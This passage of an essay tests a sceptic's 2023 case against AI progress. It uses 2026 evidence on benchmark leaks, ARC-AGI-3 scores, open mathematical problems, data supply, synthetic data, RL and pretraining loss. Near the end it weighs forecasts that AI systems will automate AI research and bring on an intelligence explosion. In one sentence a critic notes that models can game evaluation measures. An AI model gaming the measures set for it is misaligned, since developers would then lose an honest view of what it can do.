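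### The Skeptic's tests

Patel's Skeptic named SWE-bench and ARC, a series of abstract visual puzzles, as tests of real problem-solving on which models "aren't even in the running".

Scores on SWE-bench have risen from under 5% when the essay appeared to about 80% for the best models by late 2025. The later figure is for SWE-bench Verified, a corrected version that OpenAI released in August 2024. The comparison favors the newer models because they could run code and revise their work, while those of 2023 had to produce a change in a single attempt.

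A more serious problem is that some of the high scores on SWE-bench Verified may reflect memory, as the Skeptic suspected of other benchmarks. OpenAI announced in February that it was dropping the benchmark because material from it had leaked into training data and some of its tests were faulty (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should trust a coding leaderboard that doesn't publish checks for leaks and errors. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

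Memorization is easier to rule out when the code is private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from companies whose code and solutions are not on the public internet. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, or 31 of 80 if every system made the same number of attempts. Ten tasks are too few to estimate its ability precisely, but the model is unlikely to have memorized the solutions.

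The latest ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, is harder to pass from memory because it requires learning during the test. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and predict what each action will do (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve every game. When the test launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%.

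By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Many failures on the standard setup thus seem to come from models losing what they have worked out, which is a weakness of in-context learning but doesn't show that they can't learn the games.

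Scores kept rising. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and gave 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the special setup.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It described the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. Unlike the RL agent in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had prior knowledge from its pretraining, and it may also have practised on similar games. Counting actions also leaves out the computation used to choose each one. Even so, a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person is doing more than recalling its training data.

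### Open problems

Unlike a benchmark, a proof that nobody has found yet cannot leak into the training data. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how quickly this happened. Earlier in the year, when models began solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one could still suspect that nobody had seriously tried those problems or that a similar solution was already in print. In the autumn, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a problem that mathematicians had certainly tried, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million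 dollars each.

The Skeptic could instead make the weaker claim that models only recombine ideas they have memorized. This claim has some support. Patel thinks that much of the models' success comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighboring fields, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. But human mathematicians also build proofs from known ideas. A model that combines known ideas into a proof no one had found has succeeded on a case that differs from its training data, which the Skeptic said models could not do.

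None of this shows that models can learn from few examples, since the proofs only show what they can do after training. A model that masters an ARC game finishes with the same parameters it started with, so it will have to work out the rules again next time unless someone saves its notes or trains it on what happened.

This matters more in a job than in a puzzle. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Many things besides slow learning could explain that result. But an employee corrected once on how the institute checks its figures will often remember the correction the next month. A model can follow the same correction while it is in the prompt, but usually needs further training on many examples to keep following it afterward.

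## Has the shortage of data held AI back?

### How much text is left

The Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024, but training sets kept growing. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, three times what Epoch's researchers estimated in 2022 to be the entire stock of high-quality text.

Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected training sets to match it between 2026 and 2032. They thought this might happen slightly earlier if companies overtrained their models, that is, used more text per parameter than Chinchilla's proportions call for. The estimate of the stock was 25 times the one from two years earlier, mainly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train models about as well as books and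 papers do, and because models could usefully be trained on the same text several times.

The revision shrinks the Skeptic's shortfall. The 1e35 FLOP forecast implied a training set of 5.8e17 tokens, which the Skeptic took to be 100,000 times more than existed. It is about 1,900 times the revised stock of 300 trillion tokens. Filtering and repetition still couldn't make up the difference, so a 1e35 FLOP model would have to learn mostly from something other than human text. But 300 trillion tokens are enough for a compute-optimal training run of 2.7e28 FLOP, so the shortage would start to limit training much later than 2024.

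### Text written by models

The obvious worry about synthetic data is that a model can't add anything to the text it learned from. Yang and colleagues think ordinary pretraining leaves some of the information in that text unused, because it teaches a model how the words within a document are related but not how documents are related to each other. One of their examples is the paper that introduced the transformer and a program that implements it. Their method, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also describes, has three steps:

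1. Search the training set for pairs of documents with similar content.
2. Train a model to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. Give this model documents from the training set, and add what it writes to the training data.

In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained one model on repeated passes over its limited supply of text and another on 20 times as much unique text, using the same total compute for each. The synthetic documents gave up to 60% of the improvement over repetition that the extra text gave.

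Sixty percent of the gain from a 20-fold increase in text is probably equivalent to much less than a 12-fold increase, because each further token helps less than the one before. If the improvement followed the data term of the corrected Chinchilla law, it would be equivalent to about a fourfold increase. This is a useful saving, but to cover a 1,900-fold shortfall the method would need to work repeatedly on its own output, which the experiment didn't test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that purely synthetic training data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human text.

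### Attempts that pass a check

RL produces a different kind of synthetic data. In GRPO, a widely used method, it works like this:

1. Developers choose a task and a way to check the result, such as a set of tests that a program must pass.
2. The model makes many attempts at the task.
3. The checker scores each attempt.
4. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

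In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes this as spending compute to find good data and then training the model to predict it, much as it learned to predict internet text. The worry about synthetic text applies less here, because the checker adds information about whether the attempt worked, which the original text did not contain.

As the Believer acknowledged, RL is useless until some attempts succeed. Patel says this is why companies need so many worked examples from human experts, which help the model succeed often enough for RL to begin. RL has therefore replaced some of the demand for web text with demand for demonstrations in every field where a company wants a competent model.

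### Does RL add new abilities?

The Skeptic said that RL had only brought out abilities a model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found support for this. It compared pretrained models with their RL-trained versions, giving each many attempts at every problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts, sometimes hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and then solved more of the problems. RL seemed to make models more reliable at reasoning they could already produce, while narrowing the range of approaches they tried.

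Others disputed this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. RL kept its advantage when the reasoning also had to be correct. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

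The distinction between adding an ability and bringing out an existing one matters less for long tasks. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% a step, it will succeed 82% of the time. The original model arguably already had the ability, but it succeeded too rarely to be useful.

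Figures published in December 2026 give an idea of how much training after the pretraining stage can add. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses why pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several of the examples, with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

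| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5, whose pretraining was clearly better, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

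Twenty-two points is a lot. On a similar index, Epoch AI found that the best scores rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. But Epoch notes that models also began to write out their reasoning and use more compute on each answer at about the same time. One of Epoch's measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model gets only five tries and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL hadn't focused on this kind of work.

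The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows that a company could make a much better model without starting from a better pretrained one. The Skeptic's argument about supply required RL to be a minor supplement to pretraining, but RL contributed more than that. The comparison can't settle whether RL adds abilities or brings out existing ones, because pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model could do in a million attempts.

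Forethought concludes that the shortage of internet text made AI progress in 2025 slower than it would have been with more text, but that techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. This is plausible, though nobody can measure how fast AI would have improved with an internet ten times the size.

### Better text

The quality of text can also improve, even if the quantity doesn't. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much this had helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger crawl and uses a trained classifier to choose the most useful pages. They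 then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 1e19 FLOP each.

The models were trained on different texts, so their losses weren't comparable, and the comparison used their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At the largest budget, a model trained on the newer text reached the same score with 12.0 times less compute, and the newer recipes reduced the compute needed by 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, and a sum of the effects of text and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

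The supply of text hardly limited these runs because they were so small. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 1e19 FLOP needs about 5.8 billion tokens, less than OpenWebText contained in 2019. The 12-fold gain must therefore come mainly from better text rather than more text. That helps anyone with a fixed supply, but filtering can't keep yielding such gains forever, because eventually only good text is left.

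Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over fully to large models. A small model has little capacity to waste, while a large one may do better with a huge, messy dataset than with a small, clean one repeated dozens of times. They also think compute savings understate the value of better model designs, which mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. They did not test synthetic data. If it adds little, they write, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

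### The loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

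Most of the improvement came at the end. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for the released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Based on scaling laws, one would expect progress to slow, because each further reduction in loss should be harder to achieve than the last.

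The first part of the record looks rather like what the Skeptic predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Someone who looked only at pretraining in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that it had hit the data wall.

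In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, and it also had a lot of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that came out around March 2026 as the product of two years' research. If gw is right, the seven-fold acceleration is mostly catching up and is unlikely to continue at that rate. But this explanation doesn't support the Skeptic either, because it attributes neither the stall nor the recovery to the supply of text.

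The shape of the curve may also be misleading. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of its own code, so a model could improve just because its training data contained more code. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. That could have hidden some early progress, because longer tokens are harder to predict. He also reports, but doubts, Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artifact.

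General measures of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposed on 5 December, as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, a difference that loss on single tokens doesn't capture. If it is right, the fall in loss may overstate how much faster models' usefulness improved. Even so, OpenAI's pretrained models were still getting better at predicting unseen text two years after the Skeptic expected the supply of data to run out.

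### Nine orders of magnitude

The Skeptic's other number has held up less well. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 1e26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that this total includes RL. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models could still have used more, and he guesses 3e26 FLOP for one of them.

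Three years earlier, the Skeptic had counted nine orders of magnitude between the largest models and the 1e35 FLOP that automating AI research would supposedly require. The gap between 1e26 and 1e35 FLOP is still nine orders of magnitude. Yet Anthropic estimates, in a figure Patel cites, that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

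More efficient training can explain only part of the gap. Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors gives about a 44-fold saving over six years, and even a much larger saving at the frontier would leave most of the gap unexplained. The better explanation is that the Skeptic treated Barnett and Besiroglu's upper bound as a minimum.

Training with less compute also takes less text. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, a model trained with 1e26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of Epoch's revised stock. In practice companies use more. Patel and Han write that frontier models may be overtrained by up to 100 times. At the same compute, 100 times as many tokens per parameter means ten times as much text, or 180 trillion tokens. So a company may well come close to using all public text, but partly because it has chosen to train smaller models.

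### Does the inefficiency have to be cured first?

None of this lets models learn from less data. Patel argued in June 2026 that for many purposes they don't have to. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a company can train a model once and then run it in billions of sessions. If teaching the model a skill cost $100 million, that would be ten cents per session over a billion sessions.

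The arithmetic depends on the same skill being useful many times. Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data, and he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Forethought distinguishes a general lack of data from a lack of data on a particular skill. Many of these jobs have the second problem. More web pages wouldn't teach a model much about the habits of one office, which nobody has written down and which may change next month.

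AI companies hope to get around this by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers find a learning algorithm that needs less data. In June, Patel left open whether that could work, but by November he thought it would. In his essay of 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

His main reason is that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models have done so well. Mathematicians want understanding as well as settled conjectures, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes models better, which it can test without a new theory. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists some possible tests, such as loss on unseen text and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never played. The second test measures sample efficiency,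 so an automated researcher could work directly on the weakness that the Skeptic complained about.

Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's, replied that most of the work is defining measures that a model can't game and producing the data to train on them. Patel answered that improving data is machine-learning research, because the gains he and Han measured came from better filtering and similar techniques, which don't require experts in other fields. But that study covered only pretraining, and Patel himself said in June that RL depends on demonstrations from experts in each field. His answer therefore covers only the part of training where human expertise matters least.

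Forethought describes a problem for AIs that do AI research. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI invents a replacement, only a few papers will describe it, so an AI that needs a lot of data to learn will understand its own invention poorly. The AI could write the missing tutorials, though this would take resources. There is also much more data on writing code than on research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. Forethought expects such problems to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, but not to prevent one. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that further training could already turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

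When a reader asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI, Patel conceded that models are still worse than people at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor". He expects progress on the narrow task of AI research to fix this. His case depends on the research loop working, because he doesn't think current methods would enable a model to do an ordinary job.

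Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will work that well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50% and expects data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI research speeds up. Erdil also expects models to become better learners, able to beat any game on the Steam store by the end of 2027. But he doubts that better AI researchers, working with a fixed amount of compute and roughly fixed non-synthetic data, could keep finding large improvements for long enough.
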